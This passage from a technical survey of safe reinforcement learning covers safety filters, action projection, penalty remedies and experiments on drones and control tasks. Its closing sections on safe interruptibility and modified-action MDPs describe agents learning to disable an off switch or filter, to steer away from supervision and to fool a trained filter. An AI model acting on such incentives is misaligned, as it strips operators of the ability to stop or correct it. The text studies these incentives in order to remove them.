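Q(s,a⁻) − min_{a valid} [ Q(s,a) − m ]

and training reduces the square of this excess whenever it is positive. The margin m is 0.1 in their experiments, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. The loss aims to put each forbidden action at least 0.1 below every valid action, including the worst. A reward penalty guarantees only a gap from the best.

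The ordinary Q-learning loss still pulls the other way, because its target has not changed. Suppose the valid actions in a state are worth 1 and 0.8. The Q-learning target for the forbidden action is 0.99, and the frontier loss wants at most 0.7. Seurin and colleagues give the frontier loss half the weight of the main loss. If both are squared errors and the valid values stay fixed, the compromise is

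(0.99 + 0.5 × 0.7) / 1.5 ≈ 0.89

That value is still above the worse valid action's, but its gap from the best valid action's has grown from 0.01 to 0.11. A reward penalty of 0.1 would produce the same gap by lowering the target itself to 0.89, so there would not be two conflicting losses.

The frontier loss also depends on which actions are valid, but the agent only gets feedback on the action it tried. A second network therefore predicts the valid actions from past feedback. Its predictions were poor early in training, but this did not harm performance.

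One test used a MiniGrid maze with five types of room. The agent had fifteen actions, only three of which worked in any given room. An ordinary deep Q-network reached the exit about 20% of the time and typically mastered one type of room. With the frontier loss, the agent attempted far fewer forbidden actions and came close to the best policy. In a text game with 46 commands, the ordinary network solved the quest in about half of its runs, and adding the frontier loss again improved the results.

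Both tests compare the new loss with no penalty, so they do not show that it beats a reward penalty. The forbidden actions in these tests at worst wasted a step. The loss leaves the reward unchanged, so an on-policy method could use it without counting exploratory mistakes as lost return. The network can still spread the loss's effect to other states. Seurin and colleagues list continuous actions as an open problem, because the loss takes a minimum over a list of valid actions.

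*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) uses a related idea with continuous actions. It adds the constraint violation of the policy's own action to the actor's loss, while other terms train the policy to imitate the safe actions the filter executed. The critic's targets contain no penalty. The method doesn't need the minimum over valid actions because it can calculate directly how far an action violates each constraint.

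### Penalties on a drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues filtered the agent's actions during training, penalised the filter's corrections, and began every episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe path. The penalty was proportional to the squared size of the correction, the form that worked best in their trials. The update credited the proposed action.

The experiments on the simulated figure-of-eight task tested every combination of the three changes, with five training runs for each. All three together gave the highest return and the fewest violations during training. Agents that trained with filtered actions and safe starting states reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than with ordinary training, so the penalty accounts for only part of the faster learning. The penalty itself increased the return, reduced violations and made flight smoother. Without it,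 a policy may keep proposing actions that the filter has to correct, and these corrections make the motors jerk.

With the filter on, the best penalty weight, 1, gave a return of 214, compared with 200 for agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. Agents that trained without the filter but received a small penalty for actual violations reached 210. The spread was about 14 in each case, so the difference between 214 and 210 is too small to show which method is better. Training was much safer with the filter, where agents violated a constraint on 0.2% of steps, compared with 67% for the violation-penalty agents. However, filtered training took about five times as long per step.

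They then trained controllers in a second simulation and flew them on a real Crazyflie drone with the filter on. The table gives the average return over five flights, out of a maximum of 375, and the share of training steps that violated a constraint.

| Training | Return in flight | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 47.7% |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 311.7 | 14.3% |
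| All three changes, penalty weight 0.1 | 314.2 | 11.9% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 1 | 316.1 | 6.3% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 10 | 305.5 | 2.7% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 10 cut violations by more than half and reduced the return by about 3%. In simulation, a weight of 100 reduced the return by about 5%. A wide range of weights was therefore useful in both tasks, but weights at the upper end did reduce the return, as the analysis of exploring agents would predict.

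One way to limit that loss is to cap the penalty. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026), which adapts two of its three filter penalties from CBF-RL, passes the size of the correction through an exponential function. The resulting penalty cannot exceed 1 before weighting, so one large correction cannot swamp the task reward.

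## What changes when unsafe actions are moved to the nearest safe one?

When actions are continuous, a safety filter can project a blocked proposal onto the nearest allowed action. Suppose an action is a single number, such as a steering command, and the filter allows values from −1 to 1. A proposal of 0.4 passes unchanged, but proposals of 1.2 and 3 both become 1. They lead to the same next state and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the outcome how far its proposal exceeded the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, final version March 2026) calls this action aliasing.

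Aliasing stalled Kushwaha and Biron's actor-critic agents, which improve their policies by following the slope of the estimated value. Suppose each episode lasts one step and the reward is −(b − 0.5)², where b is the executed action. The best action is then 0.5, well inside the limits.

| Proposed action | Executed action | Reward | Slope of the value at the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.16 | −0.8 |
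| 1.2 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |

At 0.9 the slope is negative, so the policy lowers its proposal until it reaches 0.5. At 1.2 and 3 the value is flat, so the policy has no slope to follow. It keeps proposing a blocked action and the filter keeps replacing it with 1, which earns a reward of −0.25 instead of the 0 available at 0.5.

Aliasing doesn't reduce the reward if the best allowed action lies on the boundary. With a reward of −(b − 2)² and an upper limit of 1, the best allowed action is 1, and the filter moves every proposal above 1 to it. A policy that starts at 0.9 climbs until it passes 1 and then stops, because the slope is zero there. It may settle on a blocked proposal, but it won't continue to 2, the best action without the filter.

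When actions have two dimensions, the filter can stop the policy from improving one while leaving it able to improve the other. Suppose the allowed actions form a square, with both numbers between −1 and 1. The filter turns a proposal of (3, 0.2) into (1, 0.2), so the policy can still improve the second number, but small changes to the first have no effect. Outside a corner of the square, small changes to either number have no effect. For example, the filter moves every proposal with both numbers above 1, such as (3, 2) or (1.5, 4), to (1, 1).

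Projection also distorts exploration. If the safe range is −1 to 1 and an untrained policy picks actions uniformly between −3 and 3, two thirds of the executed actions are exactly −1 or 1, and the remaining third fall between them. Krasowski and colleagues note that replacing blocked actions with random safe ones avoids this concentration on the boundary.

All of this assumes each proposal has only one nearest allowed action. Markgraf and colleagues guarantee this by requiring the allowed set to be convex, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. If the filter also blocked everything between −0.2 and 0.2, a proposal of 0 would have two nearest allowed actions.

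### The filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare the two designs introduced at the start. If the filter is part of the environment, the learning algorithm needs no information about how the filter works. Putting the filter in the policy makes it the policy's last layer, so the policy's output is always allowed. Projection can serve as a layer because it is an optimisation problem, and software can calculate how the solution changes when the proposed action changes.

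Let P(s,a) be the allowed action nearest to the proposal a in state s. The two designs estimate different action values:

Q_env(s,a) = expected return from proposing a in s and then following the policy

Q_pol(s,b) = expected return from executing b in s and then following the policy

The filter stays on in both cases. Q_env accepts any proposal, but Q_pol is meaningful only for allowed actions, because the critic never trains on others. The update targets differ in the same way. If a′ is the policy's proposal in the next state s′, they are

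r + γ Q_env(s′, a′)

r + γ Q_pol(s′, P(s′,a′))

Without the projection, the second target would use the critic's estimate for an action the critic wasn't trained on. This can inflate the target, as described earlier.

A deterministic policy makes one proposal per state, a = π(s). The gradient that improves it is, for the filter in the environment and then for the filter in the policy,

∇J = E[ ∇π(s) · ∇ₐQ_env(s,a) ]

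∇J = E[ ∇π(s) · ∇ₐP(s,a) · ∇_b Q_pol(s,b) ], with b = P(s,a)

The factor ∇π(s) describes how the proposed action changes with the policy's parameters. The last factor in each line is the critic's slope. The second line also contains ∇ₐP(s,a), the Jacobian of the projection, which describes how the executed action changes with the proposed one.

For the first reward, −(b − 0.5)², suppose the policy proposes 3. With the filter in the environment, the critic is flat at 3, so the gradient is zero. With the filter in the policy, the critic's slope at the executed action, 1, is −1, which correctly indicates that a smaller action is better. But a small change to the proposal still leaves the executed action at 1, so the filter's Jacobian is zero, and multiplying the slope by it makes the gradient zero too.

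For the proposal (3, 0.2) in the square, the Jacobian is a two-by-two matrix with a 1 for the second dimension and zeros everywhere else. This matrix is rank-deficient, meaning that it erases at least one direction. At a corner, the Jacobian erases both. Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) named this the zero-gradient problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. They compare projection onto the non-negative numbers to a rectified linear unit, a common network component that outputs zero for every negative input and passes no gradient back for those inputs. They expect the problem to be worst early in training, when the network's proposals are often far from the allowed set.

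### How an inaccurate critic can help

The two designs lose the same information because their values are linked. Proposing a has the same consequences as executing its projection, so

Q_env(s,a) = Q_pol(s, P(s,a))

Differentiating both sides with respect to a gives

∇ₐQ_env(s,a) = ∇ₐP(s,a) · ∇_b Q_pol(s,b)

The two policy gradients above are therefore equal wherever these slopes exist, if the values are exact. In practice, neural networks only estimate the values, so the designs behave differently.

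When the filter is in the environment, the critic must learn from data that the value is flat beyond 1. A network that has learned falling values between 0.5 and 1 may not level off exactly at the boundary. If its estimate is still falling at 1.2, the policy lowers its proposal and returns to the allowed region. A designer can't rely on this error, because it could also push proposals further out. When the filter is in the policy, the projection causes the zero gradient, and no error in the critic can remove it. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that aliasing is more harmful in this second design.

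Both effects appear in an example that uses a critic trained for a single state of a simulated quadrotor. After 50 policy updates without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was also safe. With the filter in the environment, the policy settled on a blocked action, and the nearest safe action was not the best safe one. With the filter in the policy, it failed to improve in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set. In a second example, a navigation task, the policy with the built-in filter got stuck at a corner of the safe set.

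### What Q-learning needs

Q-learning doesn't use the gradient of the value with respect to the action, so flat values are less of a problem. If the filter is treated as part of the environment and the update credits the proposed action, the algorithm needs no change. It learns the values of the filtered MDP, where a blocked action is never worth more than the best allowed one, so including blocked actions in the maximum doesn't inflate the target when the values are exact.

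Krasowski and colleagues cite *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) for the claim that Q-learning needs no adaptation when it credits outcomes to the proposed action. The claim is correct for the filtered MDP, but Gros and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion for a different arrangement. In it, the agent chooses the highest-valued action from all actions, safe or unsafe, and the filter then projects that choice onto the safe set. The learned values are accurate only for allowed actions.

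Moving a blocked action to the nearest allowed one can give a poor result even if the critic values every allowed action correctly, because the nearest allowed action is not necessarily the best one. Suppose the best allowed action is −0.5, with a value of 4, and the allowed action 1 has a value of 1. The critic has never trained on blocked actions and happens to assign a value of 6 to the blocked action 2. The agent proposes 2, the filter executes 1, and the agent gets a value of 1 instead of 4.

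Gros and colleagues therefore recommend that the agent choose the highest-valued action from the allowed ones only, which makes projection unnecessary. The maximum in the update target must also be taken over allowed actions only. Sarsa needs no such change because its target uses the next action the agent selects, which is already allowed.

### What policy gradients need

For a deterministic policy with the filter built in, Gros and colleagues prove that the correct gradient must include the Jacobian of the projection. They write it as

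M = N (Nᵀ H N)⁻¹ Nᵀ

The columns of N are the directions in which the executed action can still move along the boundary, and H accounts for the boundary's curvature. If the boundary is flat, H is the identity matrix and M reduces to N Nᵀ, which keeps only the movement along the boundary. A curved boundary also shrinks that movement. For example, if the allowed actions form a disc of radius 1 and the proposal is 3 units from the centre, a small sideways change to the proposal moves the executed action only a third as far.

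Leaving out M biases the gradient. If the reward is the second one, −(b − 2)², and the policy proposes 1.2, the filter executes 1, where the critic's slope is +2. Without M, the update applies this slope as if changing the proposal would still change the executed action, so it raises the proposal. The filter still executes 1, so the slope is +2 again at the next step and the proposal keeps growing. The agent loses no reward in this state, but its behaviour without the filter would become steadily more extreme. Because a network shares its parameters across states, its proposals in other states may change too.

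With the first reward, the same omission happens to help, because the slope of −1 at the boundary pulls the proposal back inside. The correct gradient is zero in both cases, which prevents the runaway proposal but also leaves the policy stuck if it starts outside the allowed set.

Moving unsafe actions to the nearest safe one also causes a problem for policy gradients when the policy is stochastic. Suppose the proposed actions follow a bell curve centred on 1, the largest safe action. Half of them exceed 1, and the filter changes each of these to exactly 1. The executed action then has a probability of one half of being exactly 1, so it has no ordinary density at that point, and the usual policy gradient needs the logarithm of that density.

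Gros and colleagues prove that the algorithm can use the probability of the proposal instead:

∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s,b) ]

Here a is the proposed action, b is the executed one, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The proof replaces the projection with a smooth approximation that keeps every executed action slightly inside the boundary, so that each one comes from exactly one proposal. The executed action's density is then the proposal's density times a factor that depends only on the filter, so the factor disappears when the algorithm differentiates with respect to the policy's parameters. The formula follows as the approximation approaches the true projection.

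The policy update credits the proposed action with the executed action's outcome. This fits the benchmark in which PPO did badly when it credited executed actions. Gros and colleagues simulated a small system with two state variables and showed a policy improving under the formula, but they did not compare it with other ways of crediting actions.

### Where the two designs agree

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value in every state is the same in both designs. Once the filter projects its output, any policy over proposals becomes a policy over allowed actions with the same rewards and next states. Conversely, the filter leaves allowed actions unchanged, so an agent can propose whatever a policy over allowed actions would execute. The theorem doesn't cover whether a learning algorithm will find the optimum.

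A second result concerns the learning process itself. Some actor-critic algorithms, such as Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), use a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only V(s), the value of a state. They estimate the advantage from errors of the form

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This expression contains no action, so it's the same whether the action is defined as the proposal or its projection. The formula above for the policy update uses the probability of the proposal in both designs. With the same starting parameters and random draws, both designs therefore produce identical updates at every step. PPO commonly uses the same kind of critic, but Markgraf and colleagues leave PPO out of their proof because it modifies the basic policy gradient.

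Aliasing still affects these algorithms. If a policy's proposals are centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, only about one in 30,000 falls below 1. Almost all proposals then earn the same reward, so the agent learns almost nothing about smaller actions. If the centre is 1.2, about a third of the proposals fall below 1, and the agent can learn from their different rewards which way to move the policy. Random exploration can therefore provide information that a deterministic policy's gradient lacks, but only near the boundary.

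### Restoring a slope

The constant penalties of the previous section would lower the values of 1.2 and 3 by the same amount, which leaves the value flat beyond the boundary. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores the slope:

h = w ‖a − P(s,a)‖²

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty h. With w = 1, a proposed action of 3 has a penalty of 4 and a proposed action of 1.2 has a penalty of 0.04, so the policy can improve by moving toward 1. When the filter is part of the environment, the program subtracts h from the reward and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The critic then learns the expected total of future penalties along with the rewards.

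A reward penalty doesn't solve the problem when the filter is part of the policy, because the gradient still passes through the projection, whose Jacobian cancels any slope the critic learns. Markgraf and colleagues test two remedies for this design.

The simpler one, a per-sample loss, adds h to the policy's training loss. Its gradient does not depend on the critic. In the example with w = 1, gradient steps of size 0.1 lower a proposal of 3 to 2.6 and then 2.28. The proposal approaches 1 in ever smaller steps but never crosses it, because the loss falls to zero at the boundary. The loss depends only on the current correction, so it does not discourage an allowed action that will lead to large corrections later.

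The other remedy, which is new in this paper, trains a second critic to predict total future penalties. Its target is

h + γ Q_pen(s′, a′)

where a′ is the next proposal. The policy gradient becomes

∇J = E[ ∇π(s) · ∇ₐP(s,a) · ∇_b Q_pol(s,b) ] − E[ ∇π(s) · ∇ₐQ_pen(s,a) ]

The second term contains no Jacobian, so it can move the proposal even where the first term is zero. In an illustration by Markgraf and colleagues, the policy reached the interior of the allowed set when trained with this penalty critic but stopped at the boundary when trained with the per-sample loss.

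That difference depends on more than the penalty formula. In the one-step example, an exact penalty critic would have the same slope as the per-sample loss, so the proposal would also stop at 1. A penalty critic can push the proposal further inside the safe set if actions near the boundary lead to corrections later. It can also do so if the network's estimate still slopes at the boundary, so this remedy, too, can benefit from an imperfect critic.

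Lin and colleagues train the policy without differentiating the projection. Their method starts from an allowed action and finds the allowed action furthest in the direction of the critic's gradient. It moves part of the way there and trains the policy to output the resulting action. At the executed action 1, the slope is −1, so the method moves towards the lowest allowed action, −1. A quarter of the way there is 0.5, so the network learns to propose 0.5 instead of 3. Lin and colleagues prove that the version for finite state spaces converges to a point where no allowed direction gives a first-order improvement. Their neural version clearly outperformed projection-based methods on several control tasks.

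The shape of the allowed set affects how often these remedies are needed. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that projection can change abruptly between blocked actions on different sides of an edge, and that a policy can stay stuck indefinitely if projection eliminates its gradient.

### Tests with a deterministic policy

Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs on four simulated tasks. The first two were balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, where the safest states are also the most rewarding. In the third, a robot had to take the shortest path to a goal past three obstacles, at least one of which always lay between the start and the goal. The fourth was running a building's battery and heat pump at low cost while keeping the indoor temperature close to a set point.

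They used TD3, whose policy is deterministic, and A2C. They trained each configuration seven times and tested every trained policy on ten random seeds with the filter on. They tuned the algorithms' settings without a filter and then kept them fixed, except for the weight w, for which they tried four values.

The next table gives mean returns for TD3. Higher returns (closer to zero) are better. The first column of returns is for the design without a remedy.

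| Task, filter location and remedy | None | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, environment, reward penalty | −11.5 | −13.2 | −29.3 | −23.3 | −45.5 |
| Pendulum, policy, per-sample loss | −10.5 | −8.1 | −8.8 | −8.3 | −8.5 |
| Pendulum, policy, penalty critic | −10.5 | −8.7 | −7.6 | −9.6 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor, environment, reward penalty | −49.4 | −49.8 | −43.8 | −43.3 | −42.8 |
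| Quadrotor, policy, per-sample loss | −66.3 | −66.9 | −59.1 | −50.0 | −49.3 |
| Quadrotor, policy, penalty critic | −66.3 | −62.5 | −53.5 | −54.2 | −44.3 |
| Navigation, environment, reward penalty | −34.2 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −39.1 | −48.1 |
| Navigation, policy, per-sample loss | −51.3 | −26.3 | −26.1 | −28.2 | −28.9 |
| Navigation, policy, penalty critic | −51.3 | −31.7 | −31.0 | −36.1 | −42.0 |
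| Energy, environment, reward penalty | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.0 | −23.1 | −20.9 |
| Energy, policy, per-sample loss | −26.5 | −21.6 | −15.6 | −13.6 | −18.4 |
| Energy, policy, penalty critic | −26.5 | −14.6 | −12.7 | −14.4 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the environment gave much better returns than putting it in the policy on three tasks, and slightly worse returns on the pendulum. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. This supports the prediction that an exact zero in the gradient is worse than a critic that has learned to be only approximately flat.

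Both remedies for the filter in the policy helped on every task at a suitable weight. With the filter in the environment, the reward penalty clearly helped on the quadrotor, made a small difference in navigation, and lowered the return on the other two tasks at every weight. The TD3 agent on the pendulum rarely needed a correction even without a penalty, so there was little for the penalty to improve.

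On three tasks, the policy designs at their best weights did better than the environment design with a penalty, and on the quadrotor they did about as well. Statistical tests confirmed that at least one of the two remedies always matched or beat the reward penalty. But choosing the best of four weights from the test results favours the remedies over the unmodified designs, which had no such choice. Returns also varied widely between episodes. In navigation, the standard deviations were about 15 to 23, partly because each episode had a different map.

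A policy can earn a higher return without having fewer of its proposals blocked. On the quadrotor, the filter corrected the unmodified policy design about 200 times per episode. At w = 2, the per-sample loss improved the return by 17 points, but the filter still intervened 193 times. A policy that keeps proposing actions just outside the safe boundary would produce this pattern. The penalty critic reduced the count to 135, and the reward penalty, with the filter in the environment, reduced it to 46.

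The energy task shows the opposite trade-off. With the reward penalty at w = 2, the TD3 agent stopped proposing blocked actions, but its return fell from −16.1 to −20.9. With the penalty critic at the same weight, the filter still intervened about 12 times per episode, and the return was −12.6. An operator who plans to keep the filter would prefer the second agent, but one who might lose it has a reason to consider the first. The paper reports no tests with the filter removed, so the intervention counts are only indirect evidence of how the agents would behave without it.

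Putting the filter in the policy also makes training slower than putting it in the environment. Training took about 3.6 times as long for navigation, 6 times for the pendulum and 12 times for the other two tasks, with the extra time spent calculating the Jacobian. The slowdown was smallest for navigation because the filter only had to find the nearest point in a known set of allowed actions, whereas the other filters also had to check that every reachable next state was safe. The remedies added little training time, and the reward penalty added almost none. Markgraf and colleagues therefore regard the unmodified environment design as a strong baseline, especially where a good weight is hard to find.

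### Tests with a stochastic policy

Without a remedy, the two designs gave identical returns with A2C, as the proof implies. For the same reason, the penalty critic should match the reward penalty, so the table below combines them for the first three tasks.

| Task and remedy | None | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, reward penalty or penalty critic | −177.1 | −32.9 | −24.6 | −114.2 | −156.4 |
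| Pendulum, per-sample loss | −177.1 | −7.6 | −7.5 | −8.0 | −7.1 |
| Quadrotor, reward penalty or penalty critic | −66.1 | −50.5 | −52.8 | −50.3 | −51.5 |
| Quadrotor, per-sample loss | −66.1 | −67.6 | −58.6 | −62.9 | −63.8 |
| Navigation, reward penalty or penalty critic | −19.5 | −22.0 | −41.3 | −50.2 | −56.1 |
| Navigation, per-sample loss | −19.5 | −24.8 | −35.6 | −38.6 | −40.7 |
| Energy, reward penalty | −14.1 | −14.1 | −13.9 | −13.7 | −13.4 |
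| Energy, penalty critic | −14.1 | −13.2 | −13.0 | −13.2 | −13.4 |

The two energy rows should match but differ slightly, and the paper doesn't explain why. Its A2C results for the per-sample loss on this task are identical to the TD3 results, probably because of a copying error, so they are not useful evidence.

On the pendulum, aliasing hurt the stochastic policy badly. Without a remedy, the filter intervened about 170 times per episode and the return was −177. The per-sample loss, which Markgraf and colleagues apply to the centre of the policy's distribution, nearly eliminated the problem at every weight. The reward penalty worked only at the two lower weights, possibly because squared distances grow quickly, so a large weight can make the penalty dominate the task reward in the value estimates. On the quadrotor, the reward penalty did better than the per-sample loss at every weight.

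Navigation was the only task on which every remedy made A2C worse. At w = 0.1 the return fell only slightly, from −19.5 to −22.0 with the reward penalty and to −24.8 with the per-sample loss. At w = 2 it fell to −56.1 and −40.7, respectively. The shortest path runs close to the obstacles, so the best allowed actions often lie on the boundary, where aliasing reduces the reward very little. The unmodified A2C agent also had the best navigation return of any configuration, including those with TD3, so there was little room for improvement.

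The reward penalty did not reduce interventions on this task. The filter corrected the unmodified agent an average of 57 times per episode, but it corrected the agents with w = 1 or w = 2 100 times in every test episode. The penalty depends on the squared size of each correction, so an agent can keep it low while proposing many slightly unsafe actions. A hundred corrections of 0.05 add up to the same penalty as one correction of 0.5.

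## When should an agent learn as if the filter were absent?

An agent that plans as if it could execute blocked actions earns less reward under a filter. The courier robot, for example, goes to the ravine for a jump it can never make. Some researchers still recommend learning this way for agents that people must be able to stop. If interventions don't lower the agent's action values, the agent has no learned reason to avoid or prevent them.

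Suppose state S also has a switch that turns the filter off. Flipping it takes one step and gives no reward, after which the robot can go to the edge and jump. That plan is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1.

| Plan from S | Values that include the filter | Values that ignore the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Take the road | 4 | 4 |
| Go to the edge | 1.8 | 9 |
| Flip the switch, then go to the edge | 8.1 | 8.1 |

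A robot whose values account for the filter turns it off, while one whose values ignore it goes straight to the edge, because flipping the switch would only delay the jump. The second robot earns less than it could, but it leaves the filter on. This isn't guaranteed, though. If flipping the switch took no time, the last two plans would tie in the right-hand column, and the robot might flip it by chance.

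An agent can also get around a filter that it cannot switch off. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cite an experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained filter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes interruptibility among its principles for AI agents, meaning that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanism. It advises developers to build that mechanism outside the agent's reasoning. Learning action values as if interventions did not occur complements this advice, because it removes a reason to tamper.

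### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) begin *Safely Interruptible Agents* with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, the more important job. It rains on half of its trips outside, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot gets no reward on those trips, so it has more incentive to stay indoors, although the designer did not intend the interruptions to change the task.

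Their first step is to change the form of the interruption. Instead of picking the robot up, the operator temporarily overrides its actions, for example by making it drive itself indoors. The environment then follows its usual rules, and only the choice of action is different. The probability of executing action b in state s becomes

θ I(s) π_INT(b|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(b|s)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the policy it follows during an interruption. I(s) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. For the courier robot, I(E) is 1 and π_INT always walks.

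An agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act as if no one would ever interrupt it again. More precisely, for any I and π_INT there must be a schedule of θ, rising toward 1, under which the agent's own policy becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task in the long run.

Q-learning learns as if the filter were absent, provided it credits the executed action and explores enough. An interruption changes which action value the algorithm updates, but the target still uses the maximum over all next actions, including those the operator would override.

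Sarsa lacks the property because its target uses the next action the agent executes. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state example and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second state. There it can earn 1 again, unless an interruption forces an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving on is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving on is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where no one interrupts it.

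Safe Sarsa, a repaired version of Sarsa, draws the next action in the target from the agent's own policy, whether or not the operator overrides it. If the courier robot values "jump" at 10 and proposes it in E, but the operator makes it walk, ordinary Sarsa uses the value of walking and gets a target of 1.8 for "edge". Safe Sarsa uses the value of jumping and gets 9.

*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes the same repair as a corrective reward. Whenever an intervention changes the next action, the program adds the difference between the two targets, here 7.2, to the reward. Q-learning needs no correction because its target doesn't depend on the next executed action. The earlier example had a target inflated by the same 7.2, and whether that amount is an error or a correction depends on whether the designer wants the agent to account for the filter when planning.

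The same paper uses the term "effective disbelief" for acting as if an event were impossible. An agent can do this while still predicting the event correctly. For example, an agent that receives a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because its bet doesn't affect its reward if the coin lands heads.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result, which holds on average over time, for an idealised agent that can learn in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but the proof counters the claim that a sufficiently capable reward-seeking agent must resist interruption.

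### Modified-action MDPs

Langlois and Everitt generalise this model to cover supervisors that respond to the agent's policy. Their modified-action MDP adds one function to an ordinary MDP:

P_A(b|π,s) = the probability that action b reaches the environment in state s when the agent's policy is π

Without modifications, P_A(b|π,s) equals π(b|s). For the courier robot's filter, P_A(walk|π,E) = 1 whatever the policy. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the resulting distribution of executed actions the empirical policy. Because P_A depends on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulator before letting it act. It can also represent worn motors and other damage.

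They study three algorithms that learn action values. All three move the entry for the executed action, Q(s,b), toward a target, and they differ only in the next-state entry that the target uses. Q-learning keeps its usual target:

r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

Virtual Sarsa draws the next action a′ from the agent's policy, as Safe Sarsa does:

r + γ Q(s′,a′)

Empirical Sarsa uses b′, the next action that the environment receives:

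r + γ Q(s′,b′)

Each algorithm has an objective, which is the equation its values satisfy once learning settles. For Q-learning it is the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s,b) = r(s,b) + γ E[ max Q(s′,a′) ]

P_A does not appear in this equation, so its solution is the same with or without a filter. Virtual Sarsa's objective replaces the maximum with the average value under the agent's policy. Since that policy eventually always picks the highest-valued action, the solution is the same as Q-learning's. Empirical Sarsa's objective averages over P_A instead, so the filter affects its values.

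Suppose the courier robot's filter lets a jump through just often enough for the robot to learn that jumping is worth 10. The three algorithms then give these results:

| Algorithm | Q(E,jump) | Q(S,edge) | Choice in S | Proposal in E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 9 | edge | jump |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | 9 | edge | jump |
| Empirical Sarsa | 10 | about 1.8 | road | jump |

Empirical Sarsa accounts for interventions at later steps but not at the current one. It avoids the ravine, but it would still propose "jump" if it got there. If S had the switch, empirical Sarsa would also learn to flip it, because that plan is worth 8.1.

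Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives to escape modification. An agent with an adversarial state incentive steers toward situations with less supervision, for example by disabling an off switch. An agent with an adversarial policy incentive changes its proposed actions or its policy so that the supervisor does not intervene at the current step. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa have neither incentive, and empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest observed reward can have both, so they adapt to the supervisor.

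Virtual Sarsa and empirical Sarsa both learn about the current policy but reach different values, so whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not determine how it responds to a filter.

Empirical Sarsa may also fail to settle. Langlois and Everitt give an example, with a single decision and γ = 0.9, in which no policy is consistent with its own values. Action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. The supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. As long as the probability of choosing action 3 is below 1, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the agent learns to choose it every time. The supervisor then steps in, the value of action 3 falls to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and action 1 looks best again.

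### What the convergence theorem requires

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning with a table converges, with probability 1, to the optimal values of the unfiltered problem if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. They also assume bounded rewards and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/N(s,b), where N(s,b) counts how often the agent has executed action b in state s.

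Each update has the same expected target as in the unfiltered problem because it doesn't matter whether the agent or the filter chose the executed action, so the usual convergence argument applies. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if its random exploration also fades away.

A filter that always blocks "jump" in state E violates the theorem's condition. N(E,jump) stays at zero, so Q(E,jump) never changes. More random exploration does not help, because it only randomises what the agent proposes.

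The agent may then fail to ignore the filter. Suppose every entry starts at 0, the switch is at S, and the state includes the switch's position, so the table has separate entries for E with the filter on and off. With the filter on, the value of "jump" stays at 0 and the value of "edge" approaches 1.8. When random exploration flips the switch, the robot can jump, and the value of flipping the switch rises toward 8.1. The robot then learns to turn the filter off in every episode. Q-learning therefore does not remove the incentive to disable a filter if the agent can discover a blocked action's value only by disabling the filter.

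Orseau and Armstrong avoid this problem by letting some interruptions fail. In one of their schedules, on the nth visit to a state, the agent explores with probability c/√n and a requested interruption takes effect with probability 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With both constants at 1 and two available actions, the agent executes each action through exploration alone with probability 1/(2n). These probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent executes every action infinitely often, though more and more rarely.

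Under that schedule, the courier robot jumps about five times in 10,000 visits to E if it only ever jumps by random exploration, and more than 190 times if it prefers to jump throughout. Such a schedule is reasonable in a simulator or when the interruptions are only for convenience, but it is unacceptable when the filter protects the robot from destruction.

The missing experience can also come from a simulator. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) mentions a proposal to continue an interrupted episode in simulation. The real filter can then block every dangerous action, although the learned values are only as accurate as the simulator.

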